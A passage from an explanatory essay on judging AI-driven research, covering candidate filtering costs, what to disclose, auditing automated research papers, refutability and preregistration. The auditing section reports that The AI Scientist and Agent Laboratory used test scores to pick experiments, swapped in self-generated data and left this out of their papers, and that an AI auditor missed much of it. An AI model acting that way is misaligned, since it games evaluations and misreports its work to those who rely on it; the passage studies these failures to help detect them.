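| Cost of internal tests | $1,000 | – |
| Cost of external tests | $28,750 | $500,000 |
| Total cost | $29,750 | $500,000 |
| Good candidates found | 6.4 | 8 |
| Bad candidates that pass | 2.5 | 49.5 |

Used as a filter, the internal test costs $1,000, removes 94% of the candidates, and leaves an average of 57.5 for the external test. If the search can supply more candidates of the same quality, $500,000 would pay for nearly 17 rounds of filtering and external testing, which would find about 107 good candidates instead of 8.

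Filtering first misses an average of 1.6 good candidates per round. Finding them would cost another $470,250, or about $294,000 each. If the filter rejects good candidates at random, that is rarely worth paying, because another search will probably turn up similar ones. But if the filter rejects the same kind of candidate every time, further searches will not help, and the missing candidates may be the most valuable.

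Bisht and colleagues recall that in 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a crystal pattern that was impossible under the accepted theory. Other scientists were hostile for years, and Shechtman received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. A filter based on a language model's plausibility ratings might well have discarded his result.

Unusual ideas may also be scarce before any filtering. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models to suggest new hypotheses based on published papers. For a materials science paper, ten suggestions from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas by a standard measure of variety, compared with only 3.6 for ten suggestions from ten different models.

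A researcher could try to estimate the loss by giving the filter 20 past discoveries that surprised experts and counting how many it rejects. This would cost $20, though a language model may recognize famous discoveries and pass them for that reason. Sending 50 rejected candidates to the external test would cost $25,000 and reveal almost nothing, because the sample would contain only 0.1 good candidates on average.

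### What to disclose

To judge a result, readers need to know how many candidates the search tried, how it chose the winner, what data it could reach and who held the test. The number of candidates lets readers estimate how much luck inflated the winning score. The selection rule shows whether the winner was chosen using the same score that is reported. An agent with internet access may find the answers online, as AIRA2 did for its finance questions. If the developers held the test themselves, readers must trust their claim that they used it only once.

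The company could report that its search tried 200 versions in a single run and kept the one with the highest average speed on three lists. The model could read the scoring script but not customers' data. A database team with no part in the search held the sample of weekday jobs and ran the old and new programs on it once.

Researchers should also report attempts made before the official test. Vaccaro's template for registering experiments includes a question about how many prompts and models they tried while developing the plan. Researchers who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the fifteenth because it gave the result they expected, although trying that many isn't misconduct.

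Even a simple count can mislead. One group used AI to screen 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures, and reported that it had addressed 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains why 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate. Only five of the 13 appeared to be new solutions, and the other eight were existing solutions that the AI had found in the literature. Also, nobody had checked that all 700 problems were really open.

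### What an auditor can miss in a finished paper

Some AI systems carry out a whole research project and write the paper, so perhaps no person saw the failed attempts. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four kinds of failure. They invented a task that could not have been in any model's training data. Each item was a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether it was accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

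| Possible failure | How the researchers tested for it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Asked for four datasets out of 20, without revealing their difficulty | Agent Laboratory usually took the first four listed. The AI Scientist favored easy ones when it could see the best previous scores |
| Training on test data | Made 20 or 30% of the test labels wrong, so honest scores should stay near or below 80 or 70% | No use of test data in training, but some scores reached 100% |
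| Reporting only flattering measures | Offered two equally valid measures and lowered one of them | No sign of it, but the order of the measures in the instructions affected the choice |
| Picking results by test score | Reversed the test scores of five finished experiments | Both systems often followed the test scores |

The perfect scores occurred because the AI Scientist had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller selection or with data it had generated itself. The finished papers didn't always mention this.

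The clearest problem appeared in the last test, in which the researchers ranked five experiments by their training and validation results. When the test scores agreed with this ranking, The AI Scientist never chose the worst experiment. When the researchers reversed the test scores, so that the worst experiment had the best test score, it chose that experiment 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were using the test set as a validation set, and a reader of the final paper would see only a good test score.

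Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these failures. They assembled 200 projects for each type of failure, half of which had the failure, and planted some failures where natural cases were rare. The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The improvement was largest for training on test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%.

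The better-informed auditor caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, about 22% of its flags would be correct. Such an auditor can help a person decide where to look, but it shouldn't reject papers by itself. The study covered only two systems, and newer auditors may do better.

Auditors need to be able to find errors in the published logs, and this can depend on how the logs are organized. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) inserted equal numbers of errors into the records of three AI research systems. AI auditors did better with *DiscoveryAgent*'s own structured records than with another system's notebooks or a coding agent's unsorted files and logs. In 30 attempts to reproduce published experiments, *Beyond Execution* (2026) found that the most common failures were unfinished experiments (53.3%) and unannounced changes to the procedure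 (20.0%). Code with either fault can run without an error message, so a test should check more than whether the code runs.

### The refutability gap

Mossel draws on Karl Popper's view that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and argues that many claims about AI reasoning aren't yet scientific because nobody outside the company making them can refute them. When a company announces that its model discovered a new result by reasoning, outsiders can't search the training data to see whether the result was already there, perhaps in another language. They may also be unable to repeat the experiment because the company has since updated the model. Without a full transcript, they can't tell how much the scientists contributed through their prompts. And if a company says that AI made its scientists faster, it rarely shows what the same people would have achieved without it.

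Mossel proposes publishing the training method, the training data with a tool for searching them, the model and the complete transcript. This would exclude the leading commercial models, whose developers keep most of that private. It also seems stricter than necessary for refuting a claim about what AI can do. First Proof wouldn't have needed the four systems' training data to show that they couldn't solve research problems, because the proofs weren't public. The organizers also counted every attempt and published the logs. They didn't measure how much AI helps mathematicians, which would take a randomized comparison like METR's trial with programmers.

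### A registry for AI hypotheses

Bisht and colleagues propose a central public registry where AI systems would enter every hypothesis before any simulation or automated laboratory test. The software could do this automatically, so leaving a hypothesis out would be a deliberate act. Failed hypotheses would stay on record, and later systems could learn from them.

Medicine already requires clinical trials to be registered in advance, and many psychologists have adopted the practice voluntarily. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies and found statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. Studies registered in advance now tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but more careful researchers may also be more likely to register their studies.

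*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that registering a study can add stress and lengthen a project, although researchers who have done it generally recommend it. Some economists doubt that it is worthwhile when an AI experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because researchers can easily run hundreds and report one. But they can also run hundreds before registering the one that worked. Vaccaro's template asks them to disclose such trials, but a dishonest researcher could lie. A registry is therefore most useful when the researcher can't run the test in advance, for instance because another laboratory holds the data.

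Speed is less of a problem, provided that no person has to approve each entry. A search that writes hundreds of programs a night could register its plan once, then register the winner before the external test. Researchers could still test unexpected findings. The Chalmers team came across aminoadipate while analyzing a failed prediction, and could have registered the new hypothesis before running the experiment that confirmed it. The greater danger is too many entries. If a system registered both a hypothesis and its opposite, someone could later cite whichever came true, so readers would need to see the system's whole record.

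Companies may also want secrecy, since publishing a new molecule too early can prevent them from patenting it. They could register a sealed prediction instead. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) did something similar in its first round, publishing ten questions with encrypted answers and releasing the answers later. But a company could seal a hundred predictions and open only the correct one, so the registry would have to show how many each company had sealed and open all of them after a fixed period.

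Bisht and colleagues admit that getting everyone to agree to a central registry and use it would be hard. Medical journals faced a similar problem with drug trials, and in 2004 a group of leading journals announced they would stop publishing trials that hadn't been registered in advance.
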